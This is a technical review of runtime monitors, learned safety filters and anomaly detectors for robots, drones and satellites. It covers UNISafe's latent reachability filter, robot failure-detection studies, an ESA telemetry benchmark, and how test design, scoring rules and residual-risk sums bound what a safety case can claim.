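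Kurečka and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of such sets, any monitor that respects the false alarm limit can be replaced by a betting monitor that raises its first alarm at least as early on every run. Engineers still have to find good bets, and that depends on what information the monitor uses.

In one example, a robot moves left or right along a line. The model gives each move a 75% chance of going the intended way, with a margin of 10 percentage points. An unmodelled wind raises this chance to 95% for moves to the right and lowers it to 55% for moves to the left. If the robot chooses each direction half the time, 75% of its moves still succeed. A monitor that uses only the predicted probabilities and the successes can't detect the wind, however long it runs, but one that also uses the robot's position can.

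They then compared three kinds of monitor on 925 combinations of system, error and model, with a false alarm limit of 5%. All three stayed within the limit when the model was right. They also ran an idealised monitor that was given the true probabilities. Of the runs in which the idealised monitor raised an alarm, their own monitor missed 5.0%, a monitor based on prediction scores missed 15.8%, and one that learned each transition separately missed 21.5%. The last kind needs the same states to recur many times, which may not happen in a large system.

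### Monitoring the condition that the proof uses

Giacobbe and colleagues avoid some irrelevant alarms by testing only the condition the proof depends on. Their proofs use a certificate, a function of the system's state whose expected value must fall at a certain rate, or at least not rise. For a robot that must reach a target, the certificate might be its distance from the target. An error in the model matters only if it affects how fast that distance shrinks. The monitor places fair bets that gain money when the certificate falls too slowly.

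Violating this condition doesn't necessarily cause an accident. In their example, the robot either moves forward 0.01 units or slips back the same distance at each step. The proof assumes that it slips 25% of the time, so it should advance an average of 0.005 units per step. If it slips 35% of the time on part of a slope, it still advances an average of 0.003 units per step there. The certificate is no longer valid, but the robot will still reach the target.

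The monitors often detected a broken condition slowly or not at all. In a simulated building that lost 8% of its heating, one monitor detected the broken condition in all 50 runs, but typically only after about 3,000 observations. With a 12% loss, it took about 730. That monitor gave more weight to past observations from similar states, and two others that did not detected neither loss. In a system of tanks, where the condition failed in 5.5% of observations, none of the monitors detected it in any of 50 runs. Even when the condition failed at every step, after a controller lost 5% of its strength, each monitor raised an alarm in fewer than half the runs.

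For systems without randomness, a single step can show that a certificate has failed. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) verifies a neural network's certificate a short distance ahead while the system runs, which can give a warning before the system reaches a state where the certificate fails.

### Assumptions that escape monitoring

Some assumptions can fail without affecting anything a monitor observes. In *Runtime Verification*, Bollig (2026) describes a system whose faulty runs produce the same observations as its healthy ones, so no monitor can tell them apart. In another of his examples, every fault eventually becomes visible, but there is no limit on how long that takes. A drone with a single altimeter has the first problem if the altimeter's error is plausible and no other measurement depends on the true altitude. *Verified Runtime Validation for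 Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems that a monitor can only partly observe, but a better monitor still can't supply information that the sensors don't collect.

The faults that monitors watch for can also occur together, and so can the monitors' own errors. Suppose a proof needs at least one of two altimeters to be accurate, and the confidence in each is 0.9. If their faults are independent, the combined confidence is 0.99. If ice always blocks both at once, the combined confidence should be only 0.9, which makes the risk of losing both ten times higher. Two monitors that rely on the same faulty sensor may also both report high confidence. Ruchkin and colleagues derive their error bounds by assuming that, for any given combined confidence, the assumptions are independent of each other, and leave other cases to future work.

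The written list may also be incomplete, and designers won't build monitors for assumptions they don't know they have made. Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions from 104 research papers on the control, verification and monitoring of cyberphysical systems. More than half of the labels they assigned concerned the mathematical model, while only 8.5% concerned sensing and perception. They conclude that many analyses rely on accurate sensors without mentioning it.

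Testing a model's predictions can eventually reveal broken assumptions that nobody wrote down, if they change a quantity the model predicts. But it can't reveal errors in quantities the model leaves out. In Spain, even perfect predictions of voltages on the transmission grid would not have shown that power plants were about to disconnect, because many of their relays measured voltage elsewhere.

Finally, a fault may cause harm before there is enough evidence to trigger an alarm. If a drone makes ten observations a second, an alarm that needs 30 observations comes after 3 seconds. A drone that loses power at 66 metres has to restart its motors within 2.6 seconds, so even a verified fallback would be too late if it waited for that alarm. A reading to which the model assigns zero probability can trigger an alarm immediately, but a fault that produces only unlikely readings takes longer to detect.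 In the robot example, no fair bet can multiply the wealth by more than 10 after a single failure, so reaching 100 takes at least two failures, even for a gambler who is certain that the next step will fail.

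## Treating unfamiliar states as unsafe

If alarms can come too late, a system could try to avoid situations that would trigger them. Engineers can build this in by adding unfamiliar states to the unsafe set, alongside known failures, and using reachability analysis to look for ways to avoid both. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, built UNISafe, a system of this kind for robots that rely on cameras. UNISafe connects anomaly detection to reachability analysis more closely than a system whose detector only triggers a fallback. However, it uses neural networks trained on recordings for both, so the result isn't a proof of safety.

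### Safety filters built on a world model

Reachability analysis needs a rule for how the system's state changes. Nobody can write that rule for a tower of wooden blocks seen through a camera, so engineers train a world model instead. One network, the encoder, compresses the camera images into a list of numbers called the latent state, $z$. Another predicts the next latent state from the current one and the robot's action. The model can predict a long sequence of events without moving the robot by feeding its own predictions back in. Researchers call this process imagination.

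The unsafe set also has to come from examples. People label failures, such as a collapsed tower, in the recordings, and a classifier learns to give each latent state $z$ a margin $\ell(z)$ that is negative for failures.

To tell whether the robot can still avoid a failure, the filter uses a safety value function, $V$. It is the lowest margin the robot will reach if it always takes the safest action from now on:

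$$V(z) = \min\bigl\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z'_a)\bigr\},$$

where $z'_a$ is the predicted next state after action $a$. If $V(z)$ is negative, the robot can't avoid a failure. Reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error, approximates $V$ inside the world model and also produces a fallback controller that picks the safest action.

A latent safety filter checks each action that the robot's ordinary controller proposes. If the predicted next state has a value above a small threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, the fallback takes over. This check is a learned counterpart of the Simplex monitor's check that the backup can still keep the system safe. The original version, in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), avoided only known failures.

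### Imagined escapes from danger

World models can make large errors on events missing from their training data. Seo and colleagues show this with a simulated car that must avoid two areas, one of which no training run had entered. When the model predicted a drive into that area, the car's predicted position jumped to a safe place outside it.

The value function makes such errors worse because it uses the value of the best available action. Suppose a robot close to an obstacle has three possible actions, all of which end in a crash. The model has data on two of them and correctly gives them values of $-0.5$ and $-0.8$. It has no data on the third and wrongly predicts a safe outcome with a value of $0.6$. The maximum is $0.6$, so the filter treats the current state as safe and the fallback chooses the third action, even though the classifier can recognise the resulting crash as a failure.

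A detector that examined only the car's predicted state would miss the error, because that state is familiar. The anomaly score has to depend on the state and action that led to the prediction.

### The enlarged unsafe set

For its anomaly score, $u$, UNISafe uses the disagreement within an ensemble of five or ten small networks that predict the next latent state from the current state and action. If $\varepsilon$ is the alarm threshold, the unsafe set is now

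$$\{\ell(z) < 0\} \,\cup\, \{u > \varepsilon\},$$

and the margin in the value function becomes

$$\min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\varepsilon - u)\},$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. If the third action in the example has a score 0.7 above the threshold and $\kappa = 1$, its value is at most $-0.7$. All three actions then have negative values, so the filter would have intervened before the robot got that close.

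Seo and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ by conformal prediction on normal runs, which limits false alarms but not misses. In the simulations they used the 95th percentile of each run's scores instead of the highest score, because noise in the scores made the threshold too high when they used the highest. Even a normal run may therefore exceed the threshold in 5% of its steps.

The filter acts before the robot reaches unfamiliar territory. For example, a car may be heading straight at a line beyond which everything is unfamiliar. If it moves at 1 metre per second and turns by at most 1.25 radians per second, it needs 0.8 metres to turn parallel to the line. An alarm at the line would come too late, but $V$ becomes negative 0.8 metres before it.

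### A car with no failures in its training data

In their first test, Seo and colleagues simulated this car and required it to stay within 0.6 metres of a centre line. They trained the world model on images from 1,000 runs that never left this strip, so unfamiliarity was the filter's only sign of danger. Because they knew the car's equations of motion, they could calculate exactly which states were unsafe.

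The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on safe states and accuracy on unsafe states. UNISafe scored 0.94. A detector that judged only the predicted states scored 0.78, as expected given the imagined escapes. Performance also depended heavily on the threshold. When the researchers raised it by 0.3, the filter recognised fewer than half of the unsafe states.

This task suits the method unusually well because the unfamiliar states were also the dangerous ones. In another task, the car had to avoid a round obstacle, and the area beyond the edge of the picture was unfamiliar but harmless. Seo and colleagues used the car's true position to switch off the penalty there, so that the filter wouldn't treat a successful escape as a failure. A robot in the field usually lacks that information, and somebody would have to know in advance which unfamiliar places are harmless.

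The training data for the obstacle task contained 1,000 careful runs and 50 random ones, a few of which hit the obstacle. Adding unfamiliar states to the unsafe set raised the filter's balanced accuracy from 0.84 to 0.94. From 181 difficult starting positions, the car stayed safe 82% of the time instead of 63%. But with 500 or more random runs in the training data, the filters with and without this addition both scored 0.97. Treating unfamiliar states as unsafe therefore helps most when the training data has few examples of failure.

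### Pulling a block from a stack

In a harder test, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues trained the world model on 3,000 runs, both successes and failures, and tested each filter from 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
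| None | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Known failures only | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Trained on successes only | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Known failures and unfamiliar states (UNISafe) | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.38 |

Using both sources of information prevented more failures than using either alone. The comparison with the successes-only filter is not quite even, because that filter learned from 1,500 runs instead of 3,000.

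Per 1,000 starts, UNISafe had about 80 fewer failures than the successes-only filter but only about 10 more successes. In the other 70 runs, the robot ran out of time. That result is worthwhile if a stalled robot does no harm, but UNISafe had to override more than a third of the robot's actions to achieve it.

Other ways of using unfamiliarity did worse overall. A score that also counted ordinary noise reduced the failure rate slightly further, to 0.18, but 28% of runs were unfinished and the robot succeeded less often than with no filter. Another method lowered the value of actions outside the training data without measuring disagreement. It overrode 55% of actions, and the failure rate stayed at 0.41.

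With a different controller, which had learned by imitating successful runs, the filter for known failures raised the failure rate from 0.44 without a filter to 0.51, while UNISafe lowered it to 0.15. However, UNISafe also raised the share of unfinished runs from 0.04 without a filter to 0.28.

### A real robot playing Jenga

Seo and colleagues then used a real robot arm to pull a block from a Jenga tower and place it on top. Only 90 of the 720 runs they had recorded for training were failures, and those could show only a few of the ways a tower can fall. For the test, they replayed 50 action sequences that had previously brought the tower down. The tower fell in 82% of the replays with the filter for known failures and in 8% with UNISafe.

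This is a large difference on a real machine. But every replayed sequence needed interrupting, so the result doesn't show how often UNISafe would interrupt a good run.

The researchers also added a rule for situations too unfamiliar for the filter itself to handle. If the ensemble disagrees even about the fallback's action, the robot stops and waits for a person. In trials, the robot kept working when the target block had a new colour but stopped when the scene looked very different from the training images.

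### Changed physics in familiar scenes

Seo and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical guarantee covers only how the detector treats familiar transitions. It doesn't extend to the safety of the whole system, because reinforcement learning only approximates the value function. They also assume that the robot starts in a safe and familiar state, and that no unknown disturbances or visual distractions appear during operation. The last assumption is the most restrictive for resilience, since many unlisted faults are unknown disturbances. UNISafe mainly guards against a fault-free robot taking an action whose consequences the model can't predict.

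Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, tested what happens without that assumption. They trained a world model on a simulated car and then added a slippery area where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. UNISafe let the car hit an obstacle. Its anomaly score was no higher inside the slippery area than outside, because the scene and action were both familiar and the ensemble's predictions agreed on an outcome that had been right before the change. A score that depends only on the current state and action cannot detect such a change if neither reveals it.

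In a second simulation, a robot arm had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Cao and Bansal disturbed the world model by delaying its images or changing the length of its time steps. This time UNISafe had the lowest failure rate of all the filters, but it classified so many states as unfamiliar that the robot often stalled.

Cao and Bansal also replayed recorded runs on a real arm that threw a tomato into a bin with a dustpan. UNISafe prevented many failures when the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out, an unfamiliar action. It did much worse when the images arrived late, probably because an old image still looks normal. They ran these tests to promote their own filter, but the weakness shown in the slippery car test follows from how UNISafe computes its score.

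*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem in the world model's own predictions. The same type of model predicted 50 steps ahead on four simulated movement tasks. When it started from unfamiliar states, the ensemble's disagreement was high at first but soon fell to the normal level, while the error in the predicted body positions kept growing. The predictions had drifted back to familiar states that the real system would not have reached.

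UNISafe has some protection against this because $V$ keeps the worst margin along the whole imagined run, so one step above the threshold makes the run count as unsafe. But many small errors can still add up undetected if no step exceeds the threshold.

### Successors in 2026

Cao and Bansal's own filter measures the world model's recent errors by comparing each predicted latent state with the one the encoder computes from the next image. It then uses the lowest safety value within a range of states around the next prediction, and the range widens as recent errors grow. On the slippery area, the errors rose at once and the car turned away in time. In the tomato test with late images, the filter rescued twice as many runs as the best of the other filters. But it can react only after a prediction has gone wrong, and it has no formal safety guarantee either.

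The comparison has to be with real observations. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) also adjusts its caution during operation, but it checks the value function against a target computed from that same function. In Cao and Bansal's slippery area, the method's error score stayed at zero for several steps, and the car crashed.

*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026), by two of UNISafe's creators, addresses situations that are familiar but unpredictable. Suppose a robot slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The same movement may deliver the egg or flip it over, depending on how oily the spatula is, which the camera can't show. If the training data contain both outcomes, the ensemble's predictions agree, and UNISafe evaluates the action by its average result. The newer method instead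 evaluates each action by its worst plausible result.

Their method instead uses anomaly detection to discard unfamiliar predictions, which are probably nonsense, while it searches for predictions that would lead to failure. Without the detector, the filter found unrealistic failures that could follow almost every action, and a simulated arm that had to slide one block onto another never finished its task. With the detector, the arm succeeded in 73% of runs, compared with 44% without a filter. In the egg task on a real robot, planning for the worst plausible result cut the failure rate from 44% to 13%. Seo and Bajcsy note that the search can't find outcomes that the world model has never learned to represent.

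All these filters also depend on what information the encoder keeps. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) describes a central assumption that the latent state contains the features that determine safety. If the encoder maps a safe and an unsafe state to the same latent state, the filter must treat them alike.

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, calculate the minimum share of safe cases that a latent safety filter must refuse. They divide the recorded latent states and actions into cells of similar cases and count the safe cases that share a cell with an unsafe one. If 150 of 1,000 safe cases do, a filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no unsafe case must refuse at least 15% of the safe ones. In a navigation task, this share was lowest with a separate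 encoder trained only on safety labels, and the filter that used it refused the fewest safe actions. A second encoder can recover details that the first one discarded, such as the position of an obstacle, but only if the robot's sensors recorded them.

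## Tests on faults the detector has not seen

Researchers have to choose some faults to test whether a learned detector catches unlisted ones, and the faults they choose form another list. A detector that catches every fault on that list may still miss others. No test can remove this problem, but some tests depend less than others on which faults the detector's designers thought of.

### Where test faults come from

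The simplest approach is to stage the faults. In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) recreated several realistic failures in a driving simulator and monitored the obstacle detection in Baidu's Apollo self-driving software. Their monitors check whether the outputs of different modules agree, for example whether the lidar and the camera report the same obstacles.

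They compared three ways of identifying the faulty module. A deterministic method looks for the smallest set of faults that explains all the disagreements, a probabilistic method infers which modules are probably faulty, and a neural network learns to predict faults from the results of the checks. Suppose the camera reports an empty road, while the lidar and a module that fuses both sensors report a car. A camera fault alone would explain this, so the deterministic method identifies the camera as faulty. If the lidar was actually wrong and its error carried through to the fusion module, this diagnosis is incorrect, but the method has still detected a fault.

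Some of the monitors outperformed common alternatives and warned early enough to stop the car before an accident. However, the researchers chose both the failures and the checks, so the result provides little evidence about failures that would leave all the outputs in agreement.

A stricter test withholds a whole class of faults, such as frozen sensors, dropped objects or software defects. Researchers build and tune the detector without that class, test it on that class, and then repeat this for each of the other classes. Splitting individual runs at random is not enough, because a detector that has learned from 50 dropped cables would then only have to recognise a 51st. The taxiing experiment has this weakness, since rain and snow appeared in both calibration and testing. The water-plant study came closer to withholding a class, because its detector learned from altered control software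 and was then also tested on falsified network signals.

A detector trained only on normal runs has no faults in its training data, but faults can still influence its design. If researchers try several anomaly scores and report the one that caught the most test faults, they have tuned the detector on those faults. Suppose seven detectors all have a true accuracy of 70%, and researchers test each on 25 successful and 25 failed runs. Each measured accuracy has a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points, so if the results vary independently, the highest of the seven will average about 79%.

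It also helps if someone other than the designers chooses the faults. Another team discovered UNISafe's weakness on slippery ground when they tested it. Faults that occurred in operation are better still because nobody chose them, although a collection of them includes only the faults that somebody noticed.

### Five robot studies

Five recent studies tested detectors on robots that handle objects. Four of the detectors learned only from normal or successful runs, and one also learned from failures. Several studies report balanced accuracy, which weights failed and successful runs equally, so a detector that always raises an alarm, or never does, scores 50%.

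| Study | Failures in training? | Test runs | Result | Timing of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | No | 2,000 simulated, 50 real | Balanced accuracy of 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots | Before an average successful run would have ended |
| Römer and colleagues | No | Three simulated and two real tasks | 91% of failures caught, 35% false alarms | After 30% of the maximum run length |
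| Ward and colleagues | No | 16 real | 95% of failures caught, 12% false alarms | Not reported |
| *Robot-WATCHDOG* | No | 72 real, plus four tasks from a public benchmark | Correlation of 0.64 to 0.68 between alarms and real failures | Scored at every time step |
| Park and colleagues | Yes | On new tasks, 150 per simulated benchmark and 40 per real task group | Balanced accuracy of 71–89% in simulation and 91–97% on real robots | In one simulated benchmark, 2–5% of the run before the failure began |

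Most of these results concern failed tasks rather than faults. A robot can drop a cup without having any defect, and it may still place the cup correctly despite a worn gripper. The studies are therefore better evidence about recognising task failures than about recognising their causes.

### Detectors trained without failures

In one of Xu and colleagues' tests, a robot that had to put a square part on a peg might fail to pick up the part, lose its grip early or late, or leave the part tilted. The researchers also changed the conditions, for example by raising the camera 10 centimetres during a run, crumpling a towel that the robot had to fold, or pulling the towel away. They described none of these events to the detector. However, the accuracies in the table are averages that use whichever of several anomaly scores did best in each setting, whereas an operator would have to pick one score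 in advance.

Changed conditions also caused false alarms. On the real robots, the detector sometimes flagged nearly every run, including successful ones, when its thresholds had been calibrated in familiar conditions. The robot often moved slowly or jerkily in the new conditions even when it succeeded. Recalibrating on successful runs from each new setting helped, but operators can do that only for conditions they have already met.

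Römer and colleagues calibrated their detector on 50 successful runs for each simulated task and only 10 for each real one. They chose the type of threshold, and the number of recent steps to sum scores over, by how well each choice did in the evaluation. Their proven limit on false alarms does not cover the threshold they chose. With a threshold that it does cover, the detector caught 72% of failures instead of 91%, and its alarms came after 47% of the maximum run length instead of 30%.

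That threshold still caused false alarms on 16% of successful runs, although the permitted rate averaged 5.5%. The proof behind that rate assumes familiar conditions, but the tests also included blocks of new sizes and targets in new places. The proof also requires separate runs for training and calibration, and the researchers used the same runs for both. Balanced accuracy was 96% for pushing a chair but only 66% for sorting blocks.

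Ward and colleagues got the highest detection rate, but they tested only 16 runs. A technician over 7,000 miles away steered a two-armed robot as it handled cables in a data centre. Seven runs were normal and nine were failures, mostly dropped cables. Even if the detector had caught all nine failures, the true miss rate could be as high as 28% at 95% confidence. With seven normal runs, a single false alarm changes the false alarm rate by 14 percentage points.

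They also tested four disturbances in a simulation of a robot pushing a T-shaped block. They recoloured the block orange or green, and halved or removed its friction. Their detector's scores were generally higher for all four than for normal runs. The friction tests are more interesting because UNISafe missed a similar change in how a car moved. Unlike UNISafe's score, Ward and colleagues' model uses a series of recent observations and actions, which can reveal that the block is sliding differently.

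*Robot-WATCHDOG* tests detectors that follow each object's position and compare how the objects move relative to one another. The tasks were setting a table and sorting waste on a conveyor belt, plus four from a public benchmark. The failures included swapped objects, items in the wrong bin and a misplaced cup. A geometric score with no neural network of its own did better than one that learned to predict the objects' movements. After calibration, the geometric score's alarms had correlations of 0.68 and 0.64 with real failures on the two sets of tasks, compared with 0.35 and 0.57 for the learned score.

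Those figures average over thresholds that in theory allow at least one false alarm in 80 to 95% of normal runs. This overstates the problem for the geometric score, which did best at limits of 5 to 15%. Both scores also use only the position of each object's centre, which is a more lasting weakness. If the robot puts a cup in the right place but upside down, the detector cannot catch the mistake, however many normal runs it was trained on.

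### Does training on failures help?

Park and colleagues trained their detector on both successful and failed runs and tested it on tasks it had not seen. In each simulated benchmark, they used seven tasks for training and three for testing. On the real robot, they used two groups of four tasks, one with cubes and one with kitchen objects, and kept one task from each group for testing. All the failures on the real robot came from its own mistakes.

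However, a new task can produce the same kinds of fault as the old ones. The failures in the simulated tasks included dropping objects, colliding with them, picking up the wrong one and getting stuck. A robot that drops a mug has made much the same mistake as one that drops a can. The results therefore show that the detector can recognise familiar kinds of failure in unfamiliar tasks.

Park and colleagues had an AI model, GPT-5.2, mark where each simulated failure began so that they could judge the timing of the alarms. Four researchers reviewed 76 of these runs and agreed with the model's choice 91% of the time. Alarms on new tasks came slightly before the marked point on average, but this average excludes failures the detector missed.

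The percentages in the table don't show how much the failure data helped, because the studies used different robots and tasks. Four of Park and colleagues' baselines allow a closer comparison because they require no failure data. They sample several possible actions from the robot's controller and measure how much these differ. On new simulated tasks with three different controllers, the best of the four reached a balanced accuracy of 67%, 73% and 59%, while Park and colleagues' detector reached 83%, 89% and 71%.

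Failure data probably explains part of this difference, but the detectors also use different information. Park and colleagues' detector uses the controller's internal activations, while the baselines use only its proposed actions. Park and colleagues also drew 10 actions per step for each baseline, although one of these baselines originally drew 256.

Training on failures can also make a detector too specialised. Another classifier trained on failures had a balanced accuracy of 99% on familiar cube tasks but only 80% on the new one. In the kitchen, it did better on the new task (88%) than on familiar ones (78%). With only 36 to 40 test runs in each group, some of this variation may be due to chance.

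The choice of test matters at least as much as the choice of detector. All five studies tried some version of the anomaly score that Xu and colleagues based on a normalising flow. In Römer and colleagues' tests, its balanced accuracy ranged from 55% for pushing a T-shaped object to 92% for pushing a chair. In Ward and colleagues' cable test, it was about 89%. In Park and colleagues' tests on new tasks, it ranged from 55% to 84%, even though they also gave it failure data. The versions weren't identical, but with a spread this large, a detection rate measured on one task is a poor guide to the rate on another.

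### Faults recorded on satellites

Satellite measurements include faults that nobody staged. In *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry*, Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues (2024) collected 14 years of measurements from one mission and three and a half years from another. Spacecraft engineers and machine learning specialists marked 844 events in them.

| | First mission | Second mission |
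|---|---|---|
| Anomalies | 118 | 31 |
| Rare but planned events | 78 | 613 |
| Communication gaps | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 644 |

Planned events include manoeuvres, resets and calibrations that operators commanded. They are rare enough for a detector to flag as anomalies. In the second mission, a detector that flagged every marked event and nothing else would raise about 20 alarms for planned events for every real anomaly that operators needed to investigate.

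The measurements alone may not distinguish a planned event from an anomaly. A reset, for example, is an anomaly unless the operators sent a command for it. A detector therefore needs information about which commands matter. The benchmark includes hundreds of kinds of command, but its creators hid the command names to protect sensitive information, so researchers can't match a command to a measurement by name as the operators could.

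Kotowski and colleagues tested several standard detectors. The table shows the detector with the best overall score in each test. Recall is the share of events that the detector found, and precision is roughly the share of its detections that matched a marked event. Detections of planned events count as correct here.

| Test | Best detector | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mission, 6 channels | Telemanom (prediction errors), with weak alarms removed | 42% | 99.9% |
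| First mission, all channels | Telemanom, with weak alarms removed | 87% | 5% |
| Second mission, 11 channels | Isolation forest | 94% | 95% |
| Second mission, all channels | A rule that flags extreme values | 97% | 20% |

With all channels included, the best detectors found most of the events but also raised many false alarms. Without the step that removes weak alarms, Telemanom found 95% of the first mission's events, but its precision was only 0.7%. Each additional channel adds another chance of a false alarm, and a disturbance in one channel often spreads to others. Noisy and irregularly timed measurements also caused many false alarms.

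These figures are starting points, since Kotowski and colleagues mostly used default settings and didn't try to find the best possible detector. The figures also overstate how well the detectors find real anomalies, because they count detections of planned events as correct. When the researchers scored only real anomalies in the second mission, no detector could accurately pick out nine anomalies from the many planned events. A real satellite may also have thousands of channels, while these tests monitored at most 58.

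Even this benchmark can't show how many faults go entirely unnoticed. The specialists used detection algorithms to help them find labelling mistakes, which probably improved the labels. But if both the specialists and the algorithms missed a fault, it is labelled as normal. The benchmark would then count a new detector's discovery of that fault as a false alarm, and would not penalise a detector for missing it.

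### How scoring can flatter a detector

Wu and Keogh identified four flaws in popular collections of test data, and Kotowski and colleagues tried to avoid these flaws. Some anomalies are so obvious that a trivial rule finds them. Some collections contain far more anomalies than real systems do, and others have wrong labels. Many recordings end when the machine breaks down, so a detector can score well by flagging the end of each recording.

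Robot tests can have a similar bias, because failed runs often continue until time runs out, while successful runs end early. A timer that raises an alarm on unusually long runs would then catch many failures without observing anything the robot does. Römer and colleagues found this problem with detectors that add up their scores over the whole run. These detectors caught failures mainly because failed runs were longer, so their alarms came late.

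A common way of scoring detectors on time series causes a further problem. If a detector raises an alarm at any point during a fault, the scoring rule gives it credit for every time step of that fault. Suppose each fault lasts 300 steps, faults make up 2% of all steps, and a detector raises an alarm at random on 1% of steps. The chance that it hits a given fault at least once is

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95.$$

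The rule therefore credits this detector with about 95% of the faulty steps. The random alarms on healthy steps remain at 1%, so the share of flagged steps that appear correct is

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.95}{0.02 \times 0.95 + 0.98 \times 0.01} \approx 0.66.$$

The rule's extra credit makes a detector that ignores the data look fairly good. Without it, the detector would find 1% of faulty steps, and only 2% of its alarms would be correct.

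Counting each fault once, however long it lasts, avoids this inflation as long as the score also penalises false alarms. Kotowski and colleagues count faults this way and give precision more weight than recall, because false alarms waste operators' time. They separately measure repeated alarms about the same event, the timing of alarms, and whether the detector identifies the right channels. The timing measure showed that Telemanom tended to raise alarms too early, partly because it smooths its prediction errors over time.

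For robots, Römer and colleagues give an alarm halfway through a failed run half the credit of an immediate one, and an alarm at the end none. This penalises a detector that waits to see whether the robot fails. But if a fault begins halfway through a run, even a detector that reacts immediately gets only half the credit. Park and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the delay from the start of the fault, but someone then has to decide when the fault began.

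Comparing learned detectors with simple ones is another useful check, because it can show whether a good result required learning. The rule that flags extreme values beat the neural networks on the second satellite mission's full set of channels, and the geometric score beat the learned one in *Robot-WATCHDOG*.

### What a few fault classes can prove

Suppose a detector passes a well-designed test on 20 classes of faults, none of which its designers used for training or tuning, and catches all of them. Let $m$ be the share of all fault classes that it would miss. If the 20 classes are an independent random sample, the chance of seeing no misses is $(1-m)^{20}$. Setting this to 5% gives

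$$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.14.$$

Even if the detector misses none of the 20 fault classes, it could still miss up to about 14% of such classes, at 95% confidence. If it misses one, the upper limit rises to about 22%. Lowering the limit below 1% takes 299 classes without a miss.

Repeating tests on the same kind of fault doesn't help much. A thousand tests with dropped cables can show precisely how often a detector notices dropped cables, but they still cover only one class. Kotowski and colleagues' benchmark is unusually varied, with 54 classes of events, although many of those are planned. Catching 54 independent fault classes without a miss would still leave a limit of 5.4%.

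The limit also applies to the share of fault classes, which can differ from the share of faults. If one missed class accounts for half of all faults in service, the detector misses at least half of all faults.

The hardest assumption to justify is that the faults are a random sample. Researchers choose faults that they can think of, stage safely and recognise afterwards, and these may be easier to detect than the rest. Faults from past operation are less affected by this selection, but a later software update can introduce a class of fault that resembles none of the 20.

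## What a safety argument can claim

A detector's test results are only part of the argument that a system is safe enough to use. Developers of autonomous products often make that argument in a safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular application in a specified environment. If the product has a learned detector, the safety case has to cover faults inside the fault model, faults outside it, and any harm the detector causes.

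### Residual risk as a sum

Residual risk is the risk that remains when all the protections are in place. For a system with a proof, a detector and a fallback, it has three sources:

- listed faults whose protections fail
- unlisted faults that the detector misses, or after which the fallback fails
- false alarms that trigger a fallback which then causes harm

As an hourly rate of accidents, the sum is

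$$R = \lambda_L\,p \;+\; \lambda_U\,[\,m + (1-m)\,q\,] \;+\; \lambda_F\,h.$$

The hourly rates of listed faults, unlisted faults and false alarms are $\lambda_L$, $\lambda_U$ and $\lambda_F$. The rate $\lambda_U$ includes only faults that would cause an accident if nothing intervened. The protections against a listed fault fail with probability $p$, the detector misses an unlisted fault with probability $m$, and the fallback fails after a correct alarm with probability $q$. An unnecessary fallback causes an accident with probability $h$. The formula assumes that faults are rare enough to occur one at a time, and it leaves out any reduction in risk from the detector catching listed faults.

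Suppose a drone suffers an unlisted fault once in 100,000 hours. The detector misses 20% of these faults, and the fallback fails 5% of the time. The risk from unlisted faults is then

$$10^{-5} \times (0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.05) = 2.4 \times 10^{-6}$$

per hour. If listed faults occur once in 1,000 hours and their protections fail once in 10,000 times, they add $10^{-7}$. If the detector raises a false alarm once in 100 hours, and one unnecessary landing in 10,000 causes an accident, false alarms add $10^{-6}$. The total is $3.5 \times 10^{-6}$, or about one accident in 290,000 hours. Without the detector and its fallback, it would be $1.01 \times 10^{-5}$, nearly three times as high.

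This result depends on how safe the fallback is when nothing is wrong. If one unnecessary landing in 1,000 caused an accident, false alarms would add $10^{-5}$ accidents per hour. The detector prevents only $7.6 \times 10^{-6}$ per hour, so the drone would be safer without it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI-controlled robots, warns that even an immediate stop can be hazardous when a robot is balancing or carrying a load.

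### Which numbers engineers can support

The inputs to the sum differ in how well engineers can support them.

| Input | Best available support |
|---|---|
| Failure of protections against listed faults ($p$) | Proof that the design works, plus measured failure rates of the protective hardware |
| Rate of listed faults ($\lambda_L$) | Measurement |
| Rate of false alarms ($\lambda_F$) | Measurement, with a proven limit if conditions stay the same |
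| Harm from an unnecessary fallback ($h$) | Measurement |
| Failure of the fallback after an alarm ($q$) | Proof, if the fault leaves the proof's assumptions intact, and measurement on test faults |
| Rate of unlisted faults ($\lambda_U$) | Argument only |
| Miss rate on unlisted faults ($m$) | Argument only |

The fallback's failure rate is less certain than it looks, because engineers measure it on faults they know about. If unlisted faults disabled the fallback half the time, the risk from them would rise from $2.4 \times 10^{-6}$ to $6 \times 10^{-6}$.

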